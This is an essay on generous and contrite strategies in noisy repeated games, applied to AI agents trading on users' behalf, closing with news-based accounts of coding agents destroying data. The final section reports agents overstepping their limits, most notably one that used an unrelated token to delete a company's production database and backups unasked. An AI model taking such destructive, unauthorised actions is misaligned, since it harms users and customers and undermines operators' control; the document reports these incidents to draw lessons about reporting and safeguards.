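Generous tit for tat and tit for two tats fail against different partners. Tit for two tats soon stops cooperating with a partner who always defects, but a patient exploiter can take advantage of it forever. Under generous tit for tat, the patient exploiter earns no more than it would by cooperating. However, the victim keeps sometimes cooperating with a constant defector, and so scores a third of a point less per round than it would by defecting every time.

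Limited retaliation deters both kinds of partner, but each accident does more damage. It also depends on the players agreeing that a defection took place. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B starts and stops punishing one round before A does. B then sees A's last punishing move as a new defection, and the two keep triggering each other's punishment.

People and agents that take turns may do better with a rule called Forgiver, described in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013). Forgiver answers a defection with one defection, then returns to cooperation even if the partner has defected again. Suppose A and B both use it and A defects by mistake. B defects once, and A defects once in response. B has already retaliated, so it cooperates next, and so does A. The accident leads to two more defections, whereas two tit-for-tat players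 who take turns would keep defecting until another mistake.

Zagorsky and colleagues simulated a population in which Forgiver competed with 25 other simple strategies and the more successful ones spread. They tried 10,000 random starting mixes, with 100 moves per player in each game and one move in twenty going wrong. When cooperating gave the other player twice what the cooperator gave up, a cooperative group led by Forgiver won from only 33% of starting mixes, while grim trigger, which never forgives, won from 52%. The Forgiver group won from 77% when the gain was three times the loss, and from 93% when it was five times. In an endless game with the same error rate, players who always defect cannot invade a population of Forgivers if the gain is more than about 2.3 times the loss.

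This success depends on the players taking turns. If both move at once, B returns to cooperation in the same round in which A retaliates. B then retaliates against A's new defection, and the two alternate as tit-for-tat players do. An agent's designer therefore has to know whether the agent and its partners act in turn or at the same time before choosing a rule.

### How people respond to possible accidents

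*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) describes an early test of generosity in a computer tournament like Axelrod's but with noise. Tit for tat did rather poorly. The effective programs were generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. However, the result of any tournament depends on which programs enter, and real partners may behave differently.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied how people respond. They used the same game as *It's the thought that counts*, which later drew its hidden-intention results from some of their sessions. The error rate was 1/8 in the main sessions. Each of the 384 participants played at one of four benefit-to-cost ratios: 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Most people played about ten games, each with a new partner, and the analysis focuses on the last four.

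The results match the limit derived above in one respect. People cooperated in only 32% of rounds at a ratio of 1.5, where no amount of generosity can sustain cooperation, compared with 49% to 61% at the higher ratios.

People were much more lenient when accidents were possible. In the noisy games that could support cooperation, they cooperated 63% to 77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without noise. Some of the games without noise came from earlier experiments with different payoffs and shorter expected lengths, so the fairest comparison is within the Harvard sessions at a ratio of 4. There, people cooperated after a first defection 42% of the time without noise, 77% with an error rate of 1/16, and 66% with a rate of 1/8. The difference between 42% and 66% is only marginally significant (p = 0.052). Many participants said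 afterward that they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt the first time.

Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people seemed more lenient at the lower error rate. The limit on generosity rises as errors become rarer, from 0.62 to 0.67 in this case, but there's no evidence that participants calculated anything like it. The difference in leniency could also be due to chance (p = 0.071).

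Forgiveness was less common than the paper's title suggests. In the main sessions that could support cooperation, people who had stopped cooperating with a partner who defected resumed in 18% to 33% of the following rounds. At the lower error rate, the figure was 47%. An AI agent may find it easier to keep people's cooperation after a first accident than to regain it once they have started to retaliate.

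Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many people used each strategy, then simulated how many points each one would score against that mixture. The table gives the expected points per game for some of the strategies. The lenient version of grim trigger stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds in which either player defected. "Two tits for two tats" defects twice after two defections in a row by the other player.

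| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | **3.73** | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Lenient grim trigger | 2.37 | **9.03** | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | **29.67** |
| Two tits for two tats | 1.86 | 8.89 | **14.72** | 29.62 |

The figures in bold are the highest for any strategy that people used. At every ratio above 1.5, a lenient strategy earned the most. But at a ratio of 4, tit for tat was only about 2% behind, much closer than its long-run record would suggest. Games lasted only about eight rounds, so retaliation had little time to accumulate, and many partners were lenient too. Harsher strategies did much worse, with grim trigger earning 19% less than tit for two tats and constant defection 29% less. Even so, an estimated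 23% of people always defected at this ratio. They rarely tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it would have earned them more.

Most of the leniency seems to have come from people looking back more than one round, as in tit for two tats, rather than forgiving at random. Participants who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were no more lenient than others, so people were probably lenient more for strategic reasons than out of kindness. An agent could therefore have good reason to be lenient even if it doesn't care about its partner.

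FORRT's replication database record, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and counts it as successful. But leniency does not fully protect cooperation. At a ratio of 4, people cooperated less often with an error rate of 1/8 than with no errors. *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) also found that people cooperated less when random payoffs made it hard to tell what the other player had done.

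Victims outside the laboratory can often forgive part of a harm. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) gave each player ten coins per round. Each coin was worth twice as much to the other player as to its holder, and players chose how many to give away. The partner was a program that varied the timing of its moves to imitate a person. One version returned as many coins as it had received in the previous round, and the other returned one more, up to the maximum of ten. In the noisy games, the computer removed two coins from a gift in every sixth round.

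Among the 184 people in the analysis, those playing the exact version gave an average of 7.6 coins without noise and between 4.6 and 5.5 with it, depending on whose gifts the computer reduced. Those playing the generous version gave an average of 6.8 without noise and between 6.3 and 6.8 with it. One extra coin was enough to prevent the decline because it lets two players who otherwise match each other make up a two-coin shortfall within a few rounds. People also rated the generous partner as kinder and less greedy. Without noise, the generous version gained no more cooperation than the exact one, so generosity seems to have helped only when accidents occurred.

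### Partners who take advantage

The limit on *q* depends on the assumption that a partner will cooperate when doing so is in the partner's interest. Some partners defect anyway, and those who always defect benefit most from a forgiving victim. At a ratio of 4, an agent that forgives 62% of defections would try to cooperate with such a partner in more than half of all rounds. The agent can reduce its losses by starting near the limit and forgiving less as evidence against the partner grows, using the kind of record already described for judging intentions.

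A clever partner can also exploit leniency. In simulations by Fudenberg and colleagues, the best reply to the participants' strategies at ratios of 2.5 and 4 was to defect in the first round and play tit for two tats after that. No participant appeared to do this consistently, and they had little reason to look for it, since at a ratio of 4 it would have earned only 0.2% more than tit for two tats. An AI agent that searches thousands of strategies could find even a small advantage and use it against every lenient partner it meets.

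Exploitation can also spread when many copies of an AI use the same forgiveness rule. Once one customer discovers that a company's agent overlooks every first late payment, others can pay late once too. Random forgiveness below the limit is safer because even a selfish partner who knows *q* exactly does best by cooperating.

There is good evidence that people are more willing to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which almost 2,000 people played games with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

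75% of second players chose the equal split after a person had trusted them, but only 34% did after an AI agent had. Beforehand, 79% had predicted that a person would trust them and 83% that the AI would, so they had not expected worse treatment from the AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI.

In another game, people who defected against a cooperative partner would have finished ahead of it but earned less themselves. 80% cooperated with the AI, close to the 86% who cooperated with a person, which suggests they weren't merely trying to beat the machine. Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the second player could do the first a favour at some risk and with no prospect of extra gain. Of those who received the favour, 43% returned it when the other player was a person and 22% when it was an AI. People who exploited the AI felt significantly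 less guilty than those who exploited a person.

Guilt raises the limit on generosity. If defecting makes a partner feel bad, the partner gains less than *c* by doing it, so the victim can safely forgive more. Suppose guilt offsets a quarter of *c*. With the same noise and chance of another round as before, the limit at a ratio of 2 would rise from 0.24 to 0.43. A person might safely be that generous to a colleague with a conscience, but an AI agent that did the same could be forgiving too much, because the colleague may feel little guilt about cheating a machine.

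These experiments do not test forgiveness directly. People played each game only once, so the AI could not retaliate in a later round, and its choices imitated those of earlier human players. People may behave better toward a machine that can stop cooperating. But Karpus and colleagues cite research on repeated games in which algorithms led people to cooperate only while those people believed they were playing another person.

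The tendency also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), people in the United States and Japan played two games. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, whereas the Japanese participants treated both alike. An agent that is equally generous to everyone could therefore be too generous with one group of users and needlessly strict with another. It would be better for an agent to adjust to each partner's conduct than to assume the worst of everyone or judge individuals by their nationality.

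### Losses that belong to the user

In the games, the player who forgives a harm is also the one who suffered it, but an AI agent usually acts for someone else. If a supplier sends 90 of the 100 parts a user paid for, an agent that lets the matter drop is giving away the user's money. People may also treat an agent differently when they know whom they are hurting. In one set of experiments by Karpus and colleagues, people still exploited the AI in the trust game when its earnings went to an institution, though the researchers point out that an institution is not the same as a particular person.

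A move in the prisoner's dilemma determines both whether cooperation continues and who bears the loss. Outside the game, an agent can make these decisions separately. It can place the next order as usual while asking the supplier for the missing 10 parts or a refund. Whether to keep trading is a judgement about the future, which the user may well have delegated to the agent. The claim for the parts or refund belongs to the user, so the agent should have the user's permission before giving it up.

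The user could give the agent permission in advance to overlook some losses. For example, a company might let its agent overlook losses of up to $20 each, to a total of $100 per supplier per month, and require approval for anything above either limit. The monthly total limits what an exploiter can take through many small "accidents". The agent should still tell the user about the losses it overlooks, because the user may know that the supplier had the same trouble last year, or may want the money back.

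The user can lose a claim because the agent waits, even if the agent never decides to waive it. If the deadline for returning faulty goods passes while the agent is waiting to see whether the supplier improves, the user may have no remedy left. The agent should record the loss and save the evidence as soon as the harm occurs, then make the claim before the deadline. It should promise not to complain in exchange for a small credit only if the user agrees.

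An agent with many users has another reason to be careful about forgiving. Suppose a travel agent program books a hotel room for someone who will never visit that city again, and the hotel gives her a worse room than she paid for. The program may expect to send other customers to the hotel for years, so *w* is close to 1 for the program but close to 0 for her. If the program forgives the hotel to preserve good relations, she bears the loss while later customers and the company that runs the program benefit. The program should either pursue her claim or have the company compensate her.

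Retaliation also affects the user. An agent that cancels a contract after one bad delivery may leave the user's factory without parts, which could cost far more than the bad delivery did. Unless the user has authorised something stronger, the agent should begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as inspecting the next delivery or paying only after it arrives.

Sometimes the user causes the harm. A user who gives an agent the wrong file has mainly damaged their own project, and the agent has no separate loss that would justify working less well for them. It can point out the mistake, redo the work with the right file and check the next few files before using them. If the mistake has also damaged a third person's data, the agent cannot forgive that loss on that person's behalf, however sincerely the user apologises.

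## When the AI is at fault: accepting the cost

A victim can end a cycle of retaliation by forgiving, but it then absorbs the harm from someone else's mistake and may encourage more mistakes. An offender that knows it struck first can also end the cycle, by accepting the retaliation and continuing to cooperate. Game theorists call this contrition. In the theory, contrition is a rule for choosing moves and doesn't require remorse, so a program without feelings can follow it.

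Suppose a supplier's AI agent ships the wrong parts and the buyer's agent holds back part of the next payment. A supplier's agent using tit for tat would retaliate by shipping too little in the next order, while a contrite agent would ship that order in full.

### Standing

To follow this rule, a player must be able to tell a defection that starts a conflict from one that answers it. Boerlijst and colleagues do this with standing, a label of "good" or "bad" that each player carries from round to round. They take the idea from a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. The label changes as follows:

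- A player who cooperates is in good standing, whatever happened before.
- A player who defects stays in good standing only if, after the previous round, it was in good standing and the other player was in bad standing.
- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

Contrite tit for tat starts by cooperating. After that it defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not.

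Here is what happens between two contrite players when A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's standing afterward | B's standing afterward | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Good | Good | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect (mistake) | Cooperate | Bad | Good | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | Good | Good | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Good | Good | 3 | 3 |

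B retaliates in round 3 but keeps its good standing because A was in bad standing. A cooperates in the same round and regains its good standing, so neither then has any reason to defect.

Over rounds 2 and 3, each player gets 5 points instead of the 6 that uninterrupted cooperation would have given. The pair therefore loses 2 points, compared with an average of 3 under generous tit for tat. But B, the victim, recovers the lost points only if there is a round 3. If the chance of another round is 7/8, B's expected total for the two rounds is 4.375 points, while A, the offender, expects 5. Contrition doesn't help the buyer at all if the order with the wrong parts was the buyer's last.

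Accepting the retaliation is also in A's interest. If A defects in round 3, it earns 1 point rather than 0, but it remains in bad standing and B keeps defecting until A cooperates. By delaying, A gains 1 point now but loses 3 in the next round, so it should accept at once if the chance of another round is more than one-third.

Contrition also makes the victim's threat to retaliate credible. The FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* points out that tit for tat relies on threats that aren't credible. With the usual payoffs, tit for tat deters a single defection only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. Above that level, though, a victim facing a tit-for-tat player would do better to forgive and get 3 points every round than to retaliate and alternate between 5 and 0. A contrite offender doesn't strike back, so a victim who retaliates gets 5 points and then returns to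 3, which is better than forgiving.

Boerlijst and colleagues show that no finite record of past moves can replace standing. If two players have been taking turns to defect for more than fifty rounds, the last fifty look the same whoever started it, but only the player who started it is in the wrong. An AI agent that can see only its most recent messages would therefore need to store each party's standing separately.

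### Other rules that correct mistakes

Several rules besides contrite tit for tat recover from a mistaken defection. The best known of these is Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After A's mistake in round 2, the moves differ, so both defect in round 3. Those moves match, so both cooperate in round 4.

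Remorse also uses standing, but is less ready to cooperate than contrite tit for tat. It cooperates only if its own standing is bad or both players cooperated in the last round. In round 3 the offender cooperates and the victim retaliates, as before. Both are now in good standing, but they did not both cooperate, so both defect in round 4. This puts both in bad standing, so they cooperate from round 5.

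Boerlijst and colleagues also devised Prudent Pavlov, which mostly behaves like Pavlov but returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It tags its own defections to keep count and does not track the other player's standing. After A's mistake, both players defect in rounds 3 and 4 and cooperate in round 5.

The table compares the four rules when both players use the same rule. Losses are relative to 3 points a round. The last column gives each player's average after one player misreads the other's cooperation as defection.

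| Rule | Rounds of conflict after the mistaken move | Offender loses | Victim loses | A constant defector earns per round | After a perception error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5, no recovery |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3, recovers |
| Remorse | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.75, no recovery |
| Prudent Pavlov | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2.33 | 3, recovers |

Pavlov recovers as fast as contrite tit for tat, but the victim bears the whole loss. The offender gets 5 points and then 1, the same total as for cooperating twice. With these payoffs, a selfish partner can therefore cheat a Pavlov player without losing points, and gains if the game might end before the second round. A partner who always defects also does as well as it would under mutual cooperation, because Pavlov cooperates every second round.

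Pavlov has another fault that matters for an agent serving people. If it defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, the two players' moves differ in every later round, so it keeps defecting and collects 5 points each time. An agent that followed Pavlov would keep harming a patient customer who never complains. Contrite tit for tat and Remorse both go straight back to cooperating with such a partner.

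A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no other strategy can spread once everyone in a population uses it. Boerlijst and colleagues find that contrite tit for tat is stable when relationships are long and mistaken moves are rare. With the usual payoffs, the chance of another round has to exceed two-thirds for contrite tit for tat and about 0.62 for Prudent Pavlov. At these payoffs, Pavlov is borderline stable if the game is endless and unstable otherwise.

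They also ran simulations in which random new strategies kept appearing and the more successful ones spread. One move in a thousand went wrong. Of 100 runs that began with everyone defecting, 79 ended with contrite tit for tat or close variants of it when the temptation to defect was 5.5 points, and 71 when it was 3.5. Contrite tit for tat did well partly because more of the possible strategies resemble it than resemble Remorse. The simulations also included no perception errors, which contrition handles badly.

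### Generosity or contrition

Whether an agent should rely more on forgiving others or on accepting retaliation depends on whom it deals with. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the two using tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theory. Generous tit for tat, which forgives, was highly effective among players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat, which accepts retaliation, did even better among players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) had reported that a third strategy, Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations, but Wu and Axelrod concluded that it was not robust.

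The sequence of moves suggests why. When a contrite player errs against a plain tit-for-tat player, it accepts one retaliation and the conflict ends. But if the tit-for-tat player errs, the contrite player retaliates, the other copies that retaliation, and the contrite player treats the copy as a new wrong. They then take turns retaliating, as two tit-for-tat players would. Contrition ends only the conflicts that the contrite player began, whereas a generous player can end either kind. Once partners have some way of correcting their own mistakes, generosity is needed less, and its main drawback, that it lets some deliberate defections pass, matters more.

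*Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments* (Gevers, 2020), a bachelor's paper, found a similar pattern in a different setting. Simulated agents moved around a grid, played games against their neighbours for energy, and died if they ran out. Very generous strategies did well once mistakes were possible, but contrite behaviour was the most successful when mistakes were more frequent or when there were more potential defectors.

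In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original code of the 63 entries and reran the tournament with noise, reversing one move in a hundred. Tit for tat fell from first place to 28th. An entry by Otto Borufsen that resembles tit for tat, but tries to escape from alternating and mutual defection, stayed in the top ten. The winner, which had originally come 47th, cooperated in 61% of rounds, a little below the average of 65%, so being more cooperative than one's partners was no advantage in this group. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since many entrants would probably have added ways of correcting errors if the original rules had included noise.

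Generosity is therefore more useful to an agent that deals with unfamiliar partners, including people who have never thought about how to handle accidents. Contrition is better suited to a group of agents whose developers have all planned for accidents. An agent can also use both, since contrition is a way to respond to its own mistakes and generosity is a way to respond to its partner's.

### When the two records differ

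Contrite tit for tat depends on both players agreeing about each other's standing, and after a perception error they disagree. In the next table, A cooperates in round 2 but B sees a defection.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Standing in A's record | Standing in B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both good | A bad |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | B bad | Both good |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | Both good | A bad |
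| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | B bad | Both good |

B punishes A in round 3 for something A didn't do. A sees this as an unprovoked attack and punishes B in round 4, which B sees as A's second unprovoked attack. By its own record, each player has never done anything wrong, so each thinks the other is in bad standing when it strikes back and doesn't accept the retaliation as justified. They average 2.5 points a round, like two tit-for-tat players.

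An offender that doesn't notice its own mistake causes the same trouble. If the supplier's agent believes it shipped the right parts, it will see the withheld payment as an attack. Contrition works only when the agent detects its error, so an agent that faces unexpected retaliation should check its recent work before responding.

Two players using Pavlov recover from perception errors because they don't have to agree on who started the conflict. Suppose B misreads A's move and defects in round 3. The moves in that round really do differ, so both players defect in round 4 and cooperate again in round 5. The tradeoff is poor protection against exploiters.

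Yi and colleagues propose a rule under which a player judges only its own conduct. The player normally plays tit for tat, but after a defection that it recognises as its own error, it does the opposite of its partner's last move until both cooperate again. If A errs in round 2 and B uses the same rule, A defects again in round 3 while B retaliates, then cooperates in round 4 while B retaliates once more. Both cooperate in round 5, and each has lost 3 points. Players using the rule remember only the last two rounds, so they soon forget a misread move, but by then they may be caught in a conflict that only another mistake will end. Yi and colleagues therefore expect cooperation to survive only if players misread moves much less often than they make mistaken ones.

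A contrite player could instead overlook some of the defections it considers unprovoked. Generous tit for tat uses the same remedy, and the same limit on generosity applies.

### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

For contrition to work, both sides have to agree on what each of them did, whether it was wrong, whether the other side's earlier conduct justified it, and when the offender has made sufficient amends. In the game, the definition of standing settles all of these questions, but a real buyer and supplier might disagree about any of them. For example, if the contract sets a 5:00 deadline, the supplier's agent may consider a 5:10 delivery on time, while the buyer's agent calls it a breach and withholds payment. The supplier's agent would then record the withheld payment as an unprovoked wrong.

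Two rules that each correct mistakes can fail to do so when paired. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated that contrite tit for tat and Pavlov each average almost 3 points a round against their own kind when mistaken moves are rare, but only 2.33 against each other in a long game. Contrite tit for tat and Remorse average only 2.71 together, even though they use the same definition of standing, because they differ on what should follow a retaliation. If developers each build a sensible repair rule into their own agents, those agents may still be unable to restore cooperation with each other.

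Boerlijst and colleagues note that their rules of standing reflect a notion of fairness that seems rather common among people, and that if it is universal, its emergence would need explaining. They also suspect that many other ways of labelling defections could work. Agents from different developers therefore can't be relied on to arrive at the same one, so they need a way to share one.

A shared log would help establish the facts. If both agents sign for every order, message and payment, the buyer's agent can find out that the contract it never saw arrived but went to a spam folder. Two private logs are much less useful because they can differ like the two records in the table above.

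Contrition can still work when the log contains an error. Suppose the log wrongly shows that A defected in round 2, and both players accept it. A cooperates in round 3 while B retaliates, and both cooperate in round 4. The pair loses 1 point in total. If they had kept separate records and only B's had been wrong, they would have lost 1 point every round until something else interrupted them. But A loses 3 points for something it didn't do while B gains 2, which gives B a reason to tamper with the log.

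Explicit norms define what counts as a wrong. Before trading, the two agents (or the companies behind them) could agree that a delivery is late after a fifteen-minute allowance, that the buyer may then withhold 5% of the next payment, and that this settles the matter. The last term is easy to forget, but if the supplier thinks one reduced payment is enough and the buyer expects three, the second reduction will start a new dispute. Written terms won't cover every accident, and the agents would still have to interpret them the same way.

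A third party, such as the marketplace on which the agents trade, could hold the record and decide who is in good standing. This would settle disagreements that neither side can resolve alone, if both accept the third party's decisions and it has no stake in the result. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) suggests how complete such a record must be. It models groups in which people decide whether to help someone based on that person's reputation, and in which some refusals are mistaken for help. Where members can only help or refuse, a norm can keep cooperation stable if the chance of detecting a refusal, multiplied by the benefit of help, exceeds the cost of helping. If the benefit is twice the cost, the record must detect just over half of all refusals. But this result covers missed wrongs, not the false accusations that set two contrite players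 against each other.

A company could fairly easily introduce a shared log for its own agents. Sharing a log is harder between competitors, who may not want to reveal their records, and a customer dealing with a company's agent usually has no log beyond a few emails. The agent can show that customer its own record and ask what the customer saw, but it should not treat its record as a shared log.

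### Limits on accepting the cost

An agent that accepts every punishment is as easy to exploit as one that accepts every excuse, because a partner can justify any defection by calling it retaliation for some earlier wrong.

Contrite tit for tat limits how much punishment a player accepts. Once A has cooperated in round 3, it is back in good standing. If B punishes it again in round 4, that defection is unprovoked, so B falls into bad standing and A retaliates in round 5. A therefore accepts one round of punishment for each wrong and, if B punishes it again, loses one more round before retaliating. Yi and colleagues' rule similarly returns to tit for tat if the partner defects twice in a row while the player cooperates.

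In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) combined contrition with a much stricter limit, that no partner can outscore the player in the long run. They searched all of the roughly 18 billion billion fixed rules based on the last three rounds for ones that meet this limit and restore cooperation after a mistake. Trillions passed, and they picked one that is easy to describe. A player using it cooperates after mutual cooperation, accepts punishment for their own mistake, punishes a partner's defection once, and takes any chance to escape from mutual defection. In every other situation, the player defects. Two players who use this rule recover from a mistaken move as quickly as two contrite players.

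The three rounds of memory are essential because an agent that forgets how a dispute began can end up apologising to the party that started it. Murase and Baek point out that a partner could repeatedly exploit a version that remembered only two rounds. Suppose B defects, A punishes it, and B immediately defects again. Looking back two rounds, A sees its own defection followed by B's, just as it would if A had defected by mistake and B had punished it. A therefore accepts B's second defection as deserved. If B then cooperates for a round and starts again, it averages 3.25 points a round and A only 2.

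A player can safely announce this rule in advance, because knowing it doesn't help a partner come out ahead. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) extends the rule to larger groups. Players need a longer memory as the group grows, five rounds for three players and seven for four.

Even so, the rule would need changes before an AI agent could use it with people. According to Murase and Baek's list of moves, a single misread move leaves two players who follow the rule in mutual defection four rounds later, and only an accidental cooperation gets them out. Also, if the victim of a mistake doesn't punish it, the player who made it cooperates once and then defects for as long as the victim keeps cooperating. This would be indefensible in an agent that works for the public, but Murase and Baek wanted it because defectors can easily exploit a population in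 which unconditional cooperators can multiply.

False claims of harm call for a different limit. In the game, a player sees the other's moves, but an agent often hears about its mistakes from the party that stands to gain from them. Before it accepts a loss, it should look for the mistake in its own log or a shared one. If the log doesn't show what happened, the agent can still accept a few small claims, as a shop does with returned goods, and compare their number with its known error rate. Suppose an agent errs in 5% of rounds and accepts up to ten claims in a hundred rounds. A partner that adds five false claims to five true ones, and defects each time, gains 10 points, while the agent loses 15. That loss may be tolerable if it avoids disputes with honest partners, but not if thousands of partners discover the same allowance.

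The punishment can also be out of proportion to the harm. In the game, the offender loses 3 points through retaliation, the same number the victim lost through the mistake. A buyer who withholds a month's payments over one late box imposes a much larger loss than the delay caused. The supplier's agent could keep delivering while disputing the excess, which avoids a new round of retaliation without conceding the whole sum.

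The money is usually not the agent's own, so the company should set a limit in advance, as it would for losses the agent is allowed to overlook. For each mistake, it might let the agent accept a deduction on one order, up to the value of the faulty goods, and have it refer anything larger to staff.

These limits apply to bargaining between parties who can each hurt the other, not to a user's control over an agent. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and its user takes away its access to the server, the user is not defecting, and the agent may never object by working less well. It should keep putting full effort into the tasks it still has, for as long as the user wants the restriction to last.

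## Reporting the accident and deciding who answers for it

If an agent deletes a customer's records overnight, the customer may not know until morning, and even then will see only that the records are gone. Somebody has to report what happened before anyone can apologise or compensate the customer.

The agent is often the first to detect the accident. It has an operator (the person or company that put it to work) and a developer (whoever built the model or the tool through which the model acts).

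### The first few minutes

An agent that finds it has done harm should do the following, roughly in this order.

1. Stop the work that caused the harm, without starting on a repair. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse.
2. Preserve the record. The commands, their results and the times should go somewhere the agent can't edit. Tidying up temporary files at this point may destroy the evidence.
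3. Tell the person affected, or the user if the agent has no way to reach anyone else. Waiting for a full explanation uses up time in which a backup may expire.
4. Separate what is known from what isn't.
5. Help to undo the damage, but only with approval, since restoring an old backup can overwrite good data.

A useful first report could be as short as this: "At 14:02 I deleted the volume that holds your customer database. The site is down. I don't know whether a backup exists, and I have changed nothing since." The reason for the deletion can wait until somebody has read the log.

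The safe way to stop an agent depends on the job, so the operator has to decide it beforehand. For example, an agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by halting than by finishing the step.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an AI agent doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is known about the data deletion that followed comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post Crane put on X the next day.

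The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using, and the backups on the same volume.

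Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production. She and the AI Incident Database both date the deletion to Friday, 24 April. Crane told her he watched the deletion happen on his computer, then started getting texts because systems were going down.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote what he called a confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. It quoted the safety rules in its instructions and added, "I violated every principle I was given".

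On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers whose accounts no longer existed.

Crane had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. He concluded that either the answer was no or Railway had no means of recovery. Railway did have disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, explained that the deletion had made them look unavailable in the company's own interface. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, contacted Crane on Sunday and his team restored the data within 30 minutes,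 as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. If Railway had told Crane on Saturday that off-site copies existed, even without promising that they would work, he might have avoided some of the reconstruction.

The parties explained the accident differently. Crane blamed Cursor for safeguards that failed, and Railway for allowing a deletion without confirmation and keeping backups on the volume they were meant to protect. He said less about PocketOS's part, such as leaving a token where an agent could read it and having no recent copy of the data outside Railway. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Crane said every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make that option obvious.

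Railway then changed its system so that deletions ordered by a program wait 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did. In the post, Abdelwahab expressed regret about several details of the design but did not apologize. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement by the time the data was recovered. Crane had said he was appalled by Railway's response, but once he had his data back, he wrote that he had always loved the service and wanted to help improve it. He also told Leib that he would keep using AI every day.

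### Agents that reported without being asked

Other agents have reported their accidents better. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a case from July 2026 in which a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database and needs a disposable "shadow" copy to work in. It gave the command the address of the live database instead, so the tool wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated plan.

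A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was at fault, adding that it had to tell him at once. Much of the data was recovered from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill parts of the database.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, which he later recovered through Dropbox, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude came back from lunch to find a message from the agent admitting the error, according to the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва in *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*.

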